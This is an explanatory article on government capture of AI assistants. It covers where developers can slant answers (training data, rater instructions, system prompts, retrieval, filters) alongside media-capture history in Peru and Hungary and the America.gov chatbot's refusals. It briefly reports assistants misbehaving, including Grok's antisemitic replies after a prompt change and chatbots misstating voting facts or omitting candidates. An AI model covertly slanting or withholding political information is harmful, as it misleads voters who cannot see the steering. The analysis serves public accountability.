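# Institutional safeguards against government capture of AI assistants

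## What an AI assistant is and who can change its answers

Institutional safeguards against government capture make it hard for a government to take lasting control of what a nominally independent source of information tells the public. They include independent boards, protected funding and courts. Democracies developed most of them for radio and television. The same problem now arises with AI assistants, because more than a billion people use them, some to ask about politics, and a few companies decide how they answer.

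An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot or agent, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that the public uses to get answers and do tasks. Each runs on a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer sets these numbers by having the program repeatedly predict the next word across an enormous body of text. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, picks one, and repeats until the answer is complete. People at the company can change these probabilities, but they don't write the answer, and there is no stored copy to look up.

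### How many people use assistants, and for what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. A month later Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two totals cover different periods and overlap, since many people use both. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) also cites an estimate by the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT received 50% of the questions Americans asked seven assistants in June 2026, and Gemini 30%. Comscore published neither the size of its panel nor a margin of error, but if the estimate is roughly right, OpenAI and Google handle four in five of those questions.

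Most of this use has nothing to do with politics. In a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily; four in ten used them to search for information, and 13% to get news (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Worldwide, 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and only 1% call AI their main source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). By comparison, 54% get news from social media and video networks and 52% from television, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). News use may not be growing everywhere. Press Gazette noted that the Reuters Institute's figures show no rise in Britain or the United States, while Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans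 Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found a small American increase in Pew's data. Different questions and dates may account for that.

Even fewer people use chatbots for election information. In October 2026, weeks before the US midterms, Van Green (2026) found in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of adults were doing so. Of this group, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). The group numbered only 427, so each of those three percentages could be off by nearly six points. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots sometimes recommend candidates and have gotten voting facts wrong.

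So a government that controlled an assistant today would control a small part of what citizens learn about politics, though that part may be larger than the chatbot figures suggest. Search engines now put model-written summaries above their links. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes, including many who would never open a chatbot. People also use assistants to judge other sources. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news outlet is, and the Reuters Institute found this use especially prominent in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is weak.

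### Where someone can change an answer

Suppose that a month before an election, a voter asks an assistant whether the government has kept its promise to cut hospital waiting times. In this example, it has not. The national auditor has found that waits grew, but the health ministry disputes the auditor's method. The answer the voter reads depends on five things.

The model's general knowledge comes from pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from text the developer has gathered from the web, books and other sources. If the model has information about the promise, it came from this stage. The developer chooses the text and filters it by blocking certain sites, searching for keywords, or using a second model that can recognise and remove a whole viewpoint. If a filter had removed the newspapers that covered the promise, the answer might be vague, and the voter would take this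 for an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how governments and companies can misuse the methods that shape a model's behaviour, rate a change at this stage as the deepest and most laborious. It requires the whole training pipeline and a great deal of computing, and for a leading model it takes months. Outsiders can rarely detect such a change, because developers seldom publish the text. The developer can also miss it when a government censors its own country's web, which reduces the material from which every later model learns. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when users wrote in Simplified Chinese.

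The next stage, post-training, turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions in a particular manner. In the common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer the raters would prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to score well with that second model. One answer to the hospital question might open with the auditor's finding, and another with the ministry's record spending. If the company tells its raters to favour the ministry's version, and to do the same across thousands of political questions, the assistant can learn to defer to the government even on subjects no rater looked at. Some developers instead write principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own drafts. This makes it even easier to change how the assistant answers political questions, since someone only has to edit the principles and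 run the training again.

The developer controls all of this and can change it in days or weeks. An outsider could measure the shift by putting the same questions to the old and new versions. Finding out who wanted the shift, or whether anyone did, is much harder because, as Ball and Hackemann point out, companies often don't disclose the policies, methods and data behind a proprietary model.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions in plain language that the company gives the model before the user's first message. A line such as "on the government's performance, rely on official statistics" would be enough to keep the auditor out of the answer. An employee can add or remove it in minutes. Users do not normally see the system prompt, although some companies publish theirs. Crude instructions, however, tend to have noticeable side effects. After Elon Musk announced that he would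 "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, the assistant made by his company xAI, its tone shifted quickly, apparently through changes to the system prompt. Ball and Hackemann report that an instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also produced antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler. A modest instruction about hospital statistics would have no such side effects, which makes it more useful to a government.

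To answer questions about recent events, the assistant usually searches the web during the chat, and the model writes its answer from the pages returned. Ball and Hackemann's scheme of controls does not cover this step, though it matters more every year. When ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported that use of its search function had nearly tripled in twelve months. No single party controls which pages the model receives. The company picks the search index, the ranking and the sites to exclude, while publishers decide whether to let the company's software read their pages. Anyone can also publish new pages, so a ministry that puts out twenty press releases about waiting times may push the auditor's single report out of the search results without contacting the company.

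Retrieval is also the step ordinary users can best check, because assistants usually link to the pages they used. Across 27 markets, 4% of people told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. Much of that gap exists because only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so the share among those users is closer to half. But even someone who follows every link sees only the pages used in the answer, so they can't tell if the auditor's report was left out.

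The last layer consists of filters, separate programs that screen the user's question and the model's answer. A filter built to stop election misinformation might block the hospital question and return a stock refusal. The company controls the filters, though a regulator sometimes requires them. The company can add to a list of forbidden words immediately, but a filter that recognises topics needs some training of its own. Users notice a refusal, and occasionally they see the filtering happen. Journalists from the *Financial Times* watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, which Ball and Hackemann tentatively attribute to an output filter. Blocking can also be open and sensible, as when Google switches off its AI summaries for certain news searches, particularly on breaking stories, and shows links to reporting instead.

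The controls that can be changed fastest are also the easiest to reverse. An official who wanted a friendlier answer about hospitals by polling day would press for a line in the system prompt, a wider filter or a different ranking of sources, all of which the company could quietly undo after the vote. To make the slant last, the official would need it built into the model's parameters during post-training. Either way, the official would have to go to the company, which controls every step except what other people publish on the web. Ball and Hackemann accordingly describe governments as working mainly through the companies, using the force of law.

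### Broadcasters, platforms and assistants

Most of the experience with protecting information from governments comes from broadcasting, so the differences between kinds of broadcaster matter. A public service broadcaster receives public money, has a legal duty to serve the public, and is legally protected from government direction. A state broadcaster may also receive public money and carry similar programmes, but the government directs its editorial line. Commercial broadcasters are funded by advertising or subscriptions and answer to their owners. Platforms such as YouTube and Facebook mostly carry material that other people made, and exercise power by ranking and removing it.

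| Provider | Who pays | Who decides what reaches the public | Who makes the content | Who else gets the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service broadcaster (the BBC) | The public, by licence fee, tax or grant | Editors with legal protection from government | Staff and outside producers | The whole audience |
| State broadcaster (China Central Television) | The state, often with advertisers | Editors who follow the government's line | Staff and outside producers | The whole audience |
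| Commercial broadcaster (CBS) | Advertisers and subscribers | Owners and their editors | Staff and outside producers | The whole audience |
| Platform (YouTube) | Mainly advertisers | The company, through its rules and ranking | Mostly users | Anyone who opens the same post |
| AI assistant (ChatGPT) | Subscribers, businesses and some advertisers | The company, through training, instructions, sources and filters | The model | Usually nobody |

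An AI assistant's finances most resemble those of a commercial broadcaster. OpenAI has reported more than 50 million subscribers, over 40% of its revenue from business customers, and an advertising trial that reached $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. An assistant is closer to a platform in its reach and its dependence on what others have written. The public uses it partly as a public service broadcaster or a public library. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) observes that Americans now routinely ask AI how to register or where to vote, questions they once took to a librarian or an election office. But the companies behind the leading assistants have neither a public service broadcaster's legal duty nor its legal protection from ministers. If a developer took its assistant's political line from a government, the assistant would work as a state broadcaster, regardless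 of who owned the company.

The comparison weakens because an assistant composes its answers itself. When a platform removes a post, its author notices and can complain, sue or go to a newspaper, but when an assistant leaves out a fact, there is no author to notice. The auditor in the hospital example would never learn that an assistant had passed over the report. Such omissions already happen without any political motive. CyberScoop described chatbots that name the Republican and the Democrat in a race but leave out the third-party candidates, so the voter thinks only two people are running.

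Broadcasting is also public in that everyone can watch it. Opposition parties can record the evening news, time how long each side speaks and take the result to a regulator. An assistant answers each user in private, and its answers vary with the wording of the question, the earlier conversation, the user's location and chance in word selection. If two voters asked about hospitals and got different answers, they could not tell whether the difference came from chance or from a deliberate policy behind the assistant's answers.

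Researchers can ask an assistant the same question a thousand times in an afternoon, change one word, and count how often the answer changes. People who monitored television could not run such experiments on a newsroom. But researchers see only the answers given to them, so a company or government could treat a particular group of users differently without this showing up in the tests.

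## What counts as government capture

Government capture means lasting control by a government over what a nominally independent information provider says, used for the government's political benefit. Scholars of the press developed the idea after the Cold War, and most of them defined it more broadly. A ministry that dislikes an assistant's answer about hospital waiting times can publish its own figures, sue the company, ask parliament for a new law, or privately offer a contract in return for a more favorable answer. Much of this is ordinary politics rather than capture.

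### Where the idea comes from

The political scientist Alina Mungiu-Pippidi (2007) asked why the countries that overthrew communism in 1989 ended up with such different media. All of them freed and deregulated their press. Some then developed competitive politics and a varied press, while in others control returned, exercised "either directly by governments or by vested interests networked with politics". The Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA 2015) called a later version of this idea, from 2013, perhaps the best working definition. It says that captured media have failed to develop "a will of their own" and cannot do their main job of informing people, because vested interests, "and not just the government", use them for other purposes. *Media capture Toolkit for 21st century autocrats* presents these interests as seeking political influence rather than profit, so a publisher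 who drops politics for celebrity gossip because it sells better has not been captured under this definition.

Later writers paid more attention to the methods of capture. *Media Capture in the Digital Age* (Schiffrin 2017), written with Hungary, Poland and Turkey in mind, describes a soft control that resembles regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it should police. The economist Joseph Stiglitz added that the people who compromise the media are often those the media should monitor. *The Architecture of Media Capture* (Dragomir 2026) uses the term for cases where ruling elites systematically bend the news media to their own political and business ends, and contrasts this with the open censorship and state monopolies of the twentieth century. *Media Capture in Europe* (Dragomir 2019) treats capture as a process that varies in intensity, so a country's media can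 be partly captured.

All these definitions allow for captors other than governments. The encyclopedia entry *Media Capture* also lists corporate owners, advertisers and digital platforms. But a rule that stops a minister from dismissing an editor does not limit an advertiser's influence, so judging safeguards against government capture requires a narrower definition.

The narrower definition of government capture has four parts. The provider must present itself as independent, because otherwise the public knows whose views it is getting. The government must have control, meaning it can obtain answers the provider would not otherwise give, by rewarding or punishing the provider or someone with power over it. The control must last, since a company that gives in once but refuses the next time is still making its own decisions. Finally, the government must gain politically. Control is usually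 the hardest part to prove, because both sides have reason to hide it.

### What capture is not

Suppose a law requires every assistant to cite a source for health statistics. The law limits what companies can do, but it is regulation rather than capture because it applies to every company, a court can review it, and it works the same way whether the figures embarrass the government or the opposition. It becomes a means of capture if officials enforce it selectively, for instance by dropping an investigation once a company's assistant starts to favor the ministry's figures.

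Open censorship is easier to recognise than capture. If the government bans the auditor's report by decree, people know something is missing and who removed it. Capture leaves the appearance of free choice intact, so a country can have it without any censors. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) gives the example of Russia, whose 1993 constitution prohibits censorship. Within a few years, state-controlled companies owned all the national broadcasters, and most national newspapers belonged to a few wealthy people vulnerable to political pressure.

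Anyone can produce propaganda, including an opposition party that controls no media, so propaganda is not in itself capture. A captured outlet may carry propaganda, but it may also serve the government just by leaving politics out. A government speaking in its own name isn't capture either, because readers can allow for the source, as when a ministry praises its own record on its website. The same is true of a broadcaster that everyone knows speaks for the government. Turning a public service broadcaster into a state broadcaster, however, is capture, at least while viewers still believe it is independent.

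An owner's private bias can look like government capture from outside. If the head of an AI company sincerely admires the health minister and has the assistant trained to reflect that, voters get slanted answers, and the company deserves criticism for it. But the government has no control over those answers, and rules that keep ministers away from the company would not change them.

### What it costs to silence everyone

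The economists Besley and Prat worked out when a government can afford to capture the media. In their model, a politician in office is either good or bad, and voters can't tell which when they vote. If the politician is bad, either all of the country's media outlets find the same proof of it or none does. The outlets cannot invent news, so the politician's only option is to pay them to hide the proof.

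Outlets that publish the proof attract an audience and share the resulting revenue, *a*, so each earns *a*/*m* if *m* outlets publish. An outlet with nothing to report earns nothing. The politician gains *r* from winning re-election. Paying an outlet is wasteful because bribes are illegal and favours are clumsy. Giving an outlet one unit of benefit costs the politician τ units, where τ is the transaction cost.

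If there are *n* outlets and all but one have agreed to stay silent, the last one would have the whole story to itself and earn *a*, so it will refuse any offer worth less than that. Every outlet is in this position, since each can expect to be the only one to publish if it refuses. The politician therefore has to pay each outlet τ*a*, or *n*τ*a* in total. Besley and Prat prove that capture occurs if *n* is no greater than *r*/(τ*a*), and that the media stay independent otherwise.

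Suppose re-election is worth 100 to a politician, each outlet's audience revenue is 10 and the transaction cost is 2. Silencing one outlet then costs 20 (10 × 2). If there are three outlets, silencing them costs 60 and leaves a profit of 40, so the politician captures all three. With five outlets the politician breaks even, and with six the cost is 120, so the politician does not try.

The number of outlets matters only because each can demand as much as a monopoly could. If the politician only had to pay each outlet for its share of a common audience, three outlets would cost 6.67 each and six would cost 3.33 each. The total would be 20 either way, so adding outlets would give no protection.

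The transaction cost depends largely on who owns the media. Besley and Prat expect it to be lowest for state-owned outlets, unless a structure like the BBC's guarantees their independence. It is also low when the owner has other businesses, because a government can help those instead of paying the outlet directly. Until 2003 the carmaker Fiat's group controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers, and at various times after the war it stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports, subsidies for new cars and heavy spending on roads. Private companies with many shareholders should be the hardest to influence, and foreign owners may be harder than domestic ones.

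Data from 88 countries loosely fit the model. Where the state held at least 30% of the market among the five largest newspapers, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat warn that this correlation does not establish causation, and a ruler who stays for decades has more time to acquire newspapers. They also show why a lack of reported scandals is poor evidence of either capture or independence. Scandals are rare both where the media are so independent that politicians behave and where the media are so compliant that nobody hears about misconduct.

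### The price list of Vladimiro Montesinos

Bribery seldom leaves good records, but it did in Peru in the late 1990s. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and media owners, had them sign receipts, and filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare what he paid each group between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

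| Who took the money | Typical payment per month | How many Montesinos needed | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television owners | $500,000 to $1.5 million at three big channels | Every widely watched channel | More than $3 million |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Ten opposition members, for a majority in Congress | Less than $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | A majority, such as three of five on the Supreme Court | About $250,000, a rough guess |

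One of these deals meets every part of the definition of capture. Channel 2, a private broadcaster, signed a contract for $500,000 a month under which Montesinos could review each day's news before it aired. The channel also agreed to broadcast nothing about presidential or congressional candidates without his written approval, and viewers had no way of knowing about the arrangement.

The price differences fit Besley and Prat's reasoning. Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, and Montesinos could choose among 69 opposition members, so none of them could ask for much. He bribed twelve to change sides and five more to stay in their parties and inform for him. He had no such choice with television, because a single popular channel that refused could expose everything. As in the model, he also gave favours. McMillan and Zoido describe help with lawsuits and refinanced debts,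 and the state became the country's largest advertiser.

A simpler explanation, that television owners were too rich to be impressed by a few thousand dollars, probably doesn't account for the whole difference. McMillan and Zoido accept part of it. But the channels were also deep in debt, which should have made their owners cheaper to bribe.

In other respects Peru departed from the model. In the model, a politician buys every outlet or none, at one price. Montesinos paid more to channels with more viewers and left some outlets alone. On one tape he dismissed the newspaper *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, while Channel 4 reached two million people. Besides buying silence, he paid one tabloid $3,000 to $4,000 for each front-page headline. He could also use force. When Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, let it investigate the intelligence service, the government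 stripped him of his citizenship. Foreigners could not own a television channel, so a friendly judge gave control to the minority shareholders. Ivcher later said that he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months earlier. Other owners presumably took note, and may have accepted smaller bribes than the model predicts.

Montesinos left small outlets alone, which proved a mistake. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos paying another congressman $15,000 to switch parties. Channel N, a cable channel owned by *El Comercio* with only tens of thousands of subscribers, showed the tape again and again. Montesinos threatened the other channels, but they broadcast it too, and the government collapsed.

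### Where the model fails for assistants

Channel N could do so much damage because broadcasting is public. Besley and Prat assume that if one outlet reports the news, every voter learns it, but an assistant's answer reaches one person. If five companies slanted their answers about the hospitals and a sixth refused, only the sixth company's users would read about the auditor's findings, and the government would still get most of what it wanted. The government could also make agreements with only the largest companies. Comscore estimates that agreements with OpenAI and Google would cover about four in five of Americans' questions.

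McMillan and Zoido give another reason why television was worth so much. People rarely protest alone, so it matters whether they know that others have seen the same evidence. Viewers of a broadcast know that others are watching it too, but a million users could each learn from an assistant that the government had broken its promise without knowing that anyone else had learned it.

Buying an AI company's silence may also cost a government much less than buying a newspaper's. In the model, an honest outlet gains because audiences move to it, but people who don't know that an answer left something out have no reason to change assistants. Most people also choose an assistant for its help with work or study, so honesty about hospital waits would bring in little money even if they noticed. Suppose that honesty were worth 1 to an AI company, compared with 10 to a newspaper. The silence of six companies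 would then cost 12 in total, which a government with 100 to gain would easily pay.

The assumption that nobody can invent news also fails for AI assistants. An assistant can write a fluent defence of the ministry as easily as it can leave out any mention of the auditor, and it can tailor that defence to the user's objections.

Other differences help the public. Silencing every assistant achieves little while newspapers and television still report the auditor's findings, so a government would have to count those outlets in *n* as well. This protection weakens as more people rely on assistants alone. Assistants also depend on other people's reporting. If a government has already silenced its newspapers, assistants will find little to report, and the government may not need to approach an AI company. Although each answer is private, a journalist can put the same question to six assistants in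 a few minutes and publish the answer that differs. A company that refuses to cooperate can therefore still expose the others, as Channel N did.

### Hard cases

Suppose an assistant wrongly states that a mayor went to prison for fraud. The mayor sues, and a court orders the company to stop repeating the claim and pay damages. This isn't capture, even though the court has changed the assistant's answers to a politician's advantage, because anyone can bring such a case, the claim was false, and the company can appeal. Besley and Prat also separate libel law from capture. In their model, libel law affects how likely the media are to have evidence they can publish, but it doesn't directly affect whether a government can buy their silence. A harsh libel law can therefore leave voters badly informed without any capture. A ruling like the mayor's would count as capture if the government controlled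 the courts. In Peru, critical newspapers faced libel suits while Montesinos was paying judges. One useful check is whether an opposition politician with the same complaint would have won.

An owner who pleases the government unasked is harder to classify, because there may be no threat, request or payment to find. Mungiu-Pippidi's phrase about interests networked with politics would often cover such an owner. Under the narrower definition, whether this is capture depends on the owner's motive. If the company is waiting for a permit and the owner expects an assistant friendly to the government to help, the government has control without asking, provided it meets such expectations. If the owner simply agrees with the government, the government has no control. A change of government can help distinguish the two motives, since a sincere supporter goes into opposition with the party, while an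 owner who wants favours starts to please the new ministers. Fiat in Italy was probably an owner of the second kind. Besley and Prat note that observers generally saw its two newspapers as pro-government, or at least not hostile, whichever party was in office. This is weak evidence, though, because some editors defer to anyone in power.

In a third case, a model picks up a foreign government's version of a border dispute without the developer deciding that it should, because much of the web text the developer gathered came from that government's news agency. Users may be misled as badly as if a minister had dictated the answer. But the government cannot tell the developer what to do next, and the developer can remove the material once it notices. This is influence without control, even if the government published the articles hoping that developers would collect them. It would become capture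 if the developer found the problem and left it there because that government threatened to shut it out of the country's market.

### America.gov

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a website whose chatbot helps people find federal services and information. The chatbot runs on Grok and Google's Gemini. Reporters soon found that it contradicted President Donald Trump. Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that the chatbot told the Associated Press that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the 2020 result. It also said that the Constitution bars anyone from winning the presidency more than twice, and that Trump had already won twice.

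The change began during the launch event, although many accounts date it to the following day. While Trump was still speaking, the chatbot started to reply that it could not answer "political questions", including questions about the 2020 election and whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

The next day's answers were inconsistent. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the chatbot refused to answer Lotz at about 9:15 a.m. and also refused an editor in New Jersey, but gave a colleague in Arkansas the correct electoral vote count. In Florida, rewording the question sometimes changed the outcome. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was again getting the answer that Joe Biden had won. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports another refusal that day, to a question about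 fraud in the 2020 election. The chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

Nobody outside the government knows who or what caused this. The headline on Weissert's article blames the White House, but The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether officials had changed any settings. The White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated" to give accurate information. The federal General Services Administration did not immediately answer Lotz's request for details of the chatbot's guardrails.

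David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. A question about an election may be so close to the limit of what the model classifies as political that whether it answers is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may handle the question differently. The site also stores some answers for up to two hours, so a user may see an old one. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an organisation that evaluates AI, agreed that chance could be responsible, but added that the guardrails might be aligning answers with what the president or his party wants.

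Chance and stored answers explain well why two people got different replies on the same morning, but not why refusals appeared within hours of a launch that had embarrassed the president. The similar wording of the refusals suggests a written instruction to avoid political commentary, though that instruction could have been there from the start and worked unreliably. If officials added it to protect Trump, it was not very effective, given the answers about inflation and the return of the correct election result. Dated copies of the system prompt would probably settle the matter, but the public cannot see them.

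At worst, this was a deliberate change to protect the president. That would be political steering, meaning a change to an assistant's answers or refusals made to favour or protect a political actor or position. It would not be capture, because America.gov represents the government and its users know that. Steering would still matter, especially as the government plans to release a version in early 2027 that lets people complete federal forms and applications. It would become capture if the government used its position as a customer to make the companies behind Gemini and Grok change those assistants' answers for everyone else.

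## How governments took control of broadcasters and platforms

Montesinos bribed television owners in secret, but most governments that have since taken over broadcasters and platforms did so openly, through laws, budgets, purchases and appointments, each of which looked fairly ordinary on its own. Hungary is among the best-documented cases because researchers measured several of the steps and a new government began to undo them in 2026.

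### Hungary's regulator and public broadcaster

In the spring of 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to change any law. A new media law created a regulator with a five-member Media Council to award radio frequencies, rule on media mergers and fine broadcasters. Fidesz had enough seats to elect the council's members alone, despite the law's apparent safeguards. Members served nine years, took instructions from nobody and needed two thirds of the votes in parliament to be elected, a threshold that usually forces a government to agree on names with the opposition.

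Fidesz alone held two thirds of the seats in parliament, so it filled all five council seats in 2010 and again in 2019. The opposition tried to nominate candidates in 2019 but failed because the nominating committee could not act without Fidesz's votes (Nemeth 2025, *Media Capture Monitoring Report*). In 2021, a few months before an election, the council's president resigned early, and Fidesz appointed András Koltay to a new nine-year term. Reformers like long terms because they protect a regulator from the next government, but in Hungary they also allowed the governing party's appointees to stay in office even if it lost the next election.

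The council then decided who could broadcast and which media companies could merge. In 2011 it blocked a merger between two foreign newspaper publishers, Axel Springer and Ringier. They had to sell a large part of their holdings, and investors friendly to Fidesz ended up with much of that market. According to the Hungarian monitoring group Mérték, radio stations that served Fidesz's interests won three quarters of all media tenders between 2018 and 2021. Klubrádió, a critical talk station, lost its Budapest frequency in 2021 after the council refused to renew its licence over late paperwork. Losing applicants could sue, but a lawsuit did not suspend the decision, and a court could only annul it and send it back to the same council. The council made 917 decisions in 2024 and faced nine new lawsuits.

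Fidesz took control of the public service broadcaster while leaving the legal guarantee of its independence in place. A company called Duna was legally the broadcaster, and from 2015 it covered public television, public radio and the national news agency. But a separate fund, MTVA, held the budget and produced almost all the programmes, and the law on public service broadcasting did not apply to MTVA. The Media Council supervised MTVA and chose its chief executive.

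Duna had a board of trustees that included opposition members. The Media Council nominated one candidate for Duna's chief executive, and two thirds of the trustees had to approve the choice. If they didn't, the process started again, and in later rounds a simple majority was enough. The council also appointed the board's chair and one other trustee, so opposition members could delay an appointment but had little chance of stopping it.

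After the 2010 election, Hungary's public broadcaster dismissed more than 1,600 journalists and other staff in phases and replaced them with people closer to the government. Nemeth describes a leaked recording from 2019 in which a senior editor tells the newsroom that the broadcaster is not on the opposition's side and that anyone who objects should quit. Ministry press officers regularly told journalists which parts of a story to stress or leave out. During the 2022 campaign, public television gave the opposition's candidate for prime minister five minutes of live airtime, the legal minimum, and then broadcast long extracts from a speech by Orbán.

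Monitors of the main evening news found that government politicians received 73% of politicians' airtime between February and July 2025. Ministers make more news than their opponents in any country, so the tone of the coverage is better evidence than the share of airtime. The same monitors found that the bulletin consistently showed government figures in a good light, and covered Péter Magyar, whose new party Tisza led the polls, almost only through scandals. The Media Council looked at twelve complaints about public media in the first eight and a half months of 2025. It dropped eleven and imposed one fine of 100,000 forints (about €250), in a year when MTVA's budget was 165 billion forints.

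Nemeth compared Hungary's public media with the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law that requires member states to protect public broadcasters from political interference. Hungary's law on public media met the Act's requirements, but its practice did not. Scholars call the independence promised by statute formal and the independence broadcasters have in practice de facto. Hungary's public media had a good deal of formal independence for sixteen years, but a ministry press officer still phoned the newsroom.

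### Advertising in exchange for coverage

In Hungary, many private newspapers came to depend on state advertising, which at times made up over 30% of the market. No law set out how officials should choose where to place it. From 2014 a central office planned the campaigns of ministries and other public bodies. The office answered to Antal Rogán, whom Telex's *Fidesz-friendly media outlets did not necessarily need readers to attract billions* (2026) calls the most influential minister in Orbán's governments. It passed the work to a group of marketing companies, which placed the advertisements in government-friendly outlets. Several of those outlets stayed outside the main pro-government publishing group, and Telex suggests this was presumably to make them look independent.

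Some outlets got 75% to 80% of their revenue from state advertising, so they could ignore the size of their audience. Two Hungarian media companies told the European Commission in 2025 that about €1.1 billion in state advertising had gone to pro-government media between 2015 and 2023. The two companies were competitors with an interest in a high figure, but nobody disputes that the sums were large. Many private companies also stayed on good terms with the government by not advertising in newspapers that criticized it. Nemeth adds that the state sometimes bought advertising in independent outlets too, to make them dependent on money it could later withdraw.

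None of this proves that the money changed what newspapers printed. A conservative newspaper may praise a conservative government out of conviction, and a state lottery may advertise in it because its readers buy lottery tickets. *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021) addresses both possibilities by examining what happened when ownership or political connections suddenly changed.

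Szeidl and Szucs compared state-owned companies' advertising with that of private companies. If state-owned companies had chosen where to advertise based on readership, private companies should have made similar choices, and a change of government should have made no difference. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that state-owned companies tilted their spending heavily towards newspapers and billboards with political connections, but only under right-wing governments.

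Szeidl and Szucs's 2017 working paper compared coverage in Hungary before and after a quarrel between Viktor Orbán and his old friend Lajos Simicska, who owned a large part of the media that the government favoured. Before the two men broke with each other publicly in February 2015, Simicska's newspaper covered corruption less than the main opposition newspaper did. Afterwards the difference disappeared, and the government stopped favouring Simicska's media.

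A quarrel can change an owner's opinions as well as their income, so the break alone cannot separate the effect of money from that of conviction. The 2021 version therefore adds a statistical model that follows changes in coverage under the same owner, and concludes that both money and conviction played a part. It also points out that government advertising makes a newspaper more profitable for the government's friends than for anyone else, so they are the ones who buy newspapers. An owner who sincerely agrees with the government may own the newspaper only because of the government's money, which makes private bias harder to distinguish from capture.

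After Simicska's break with Orbán, state advertising moved from Simicska's companies to new owners close to the government. Bátorfy and Urbán (2020) trace this shift in detail in *State advertising as an instrument of transformation of the media market*. Lőrinc Mészáros, a childhood friend of Orbán's, was among the businessmen who competed to replace Simicska, according to *The rise of KESMA* by the International Press Institute, a press freedom group. Allied owners also closed newspapers. The left-liberal daily *Népszabadság* shut in 2016.

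On 28 November 2018 these owners gave 476 newspapers, websites, radio stations and television channels to a new foundation, KESMA, for nothing in return. The outlets came from 15 publishers and had combined revenue of about €170 million, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian government decree hinders antitrust inspection of giant right-wing media holding* (2018). A week later the government declared the transfer a matter of national strategic importance, citing the public interest in saving print media.

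That decree barred the competition authority from reviewing the merger. A Budapest court reviewed the case and faulted only the form of the authority's paperwork. According to the Hungarian Competition Authority's *The GVH cannot examine the KESMA merger* (2020), the court held that competition law does not cover a merger the government has declared strategic, even if the parties have already notified the authority. As far as anyone has shown, the court correctly applied a law that let the government make the final decision.

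Since the outlets already supported Orbán, the transfer cannot have added much favorable coverage. It probably served mainly to prevent another owner from breaking with him, as Simicska had. In Besley and Prat's model, a government's costs rise with the number of owners who could each turn against it, and KESMA reduced fifteen publishers to one foundation. IPI's *Tisza's victory offers historic opportunity for media freedom reform in Hungary* (2026) estimates that Fidesz directly or indirectly controlled 80% of the media market by the end of Orbán's rule.

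### Undoing it in 2026

Fidesz still lost the election on 12 April 2026. Magyar's party won its own two-thirds majority with much of the media against it, so capture on this scale does not guarantee re-election. The Star's *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026) reported that the tone of public media changed overnight, before the new government had taken office. More than 90 journalists at the state news agency signed a letter against censorship. Some of them may have been waiting years for the chance, but newsrooms that changed their line the week Fidesz lost had presumably not been acting on conviction before.

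Hungary's parliament passed a new media law by 145 votes to 39 on 23 June, eleven days after the government submitted it. *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting* (Sorbán, 2026) sets out the main provisions, which took effect four days later. The law ended the terms of all Media Council members and of the broadcaster's trustees and executives. It dissolved Duna and MTVA and split their work between a radio and television company and a news agency. A new Independent Public Media Board supervises both companies. The governing party, the opposition and professional media organisations each nominate three of its nine members. A separate council of 18, with delegates from bodies such as the Academy of Sciences, the churches and the Olympic committee, writes a charter of the broadcaster's duties and reviews its work each year.

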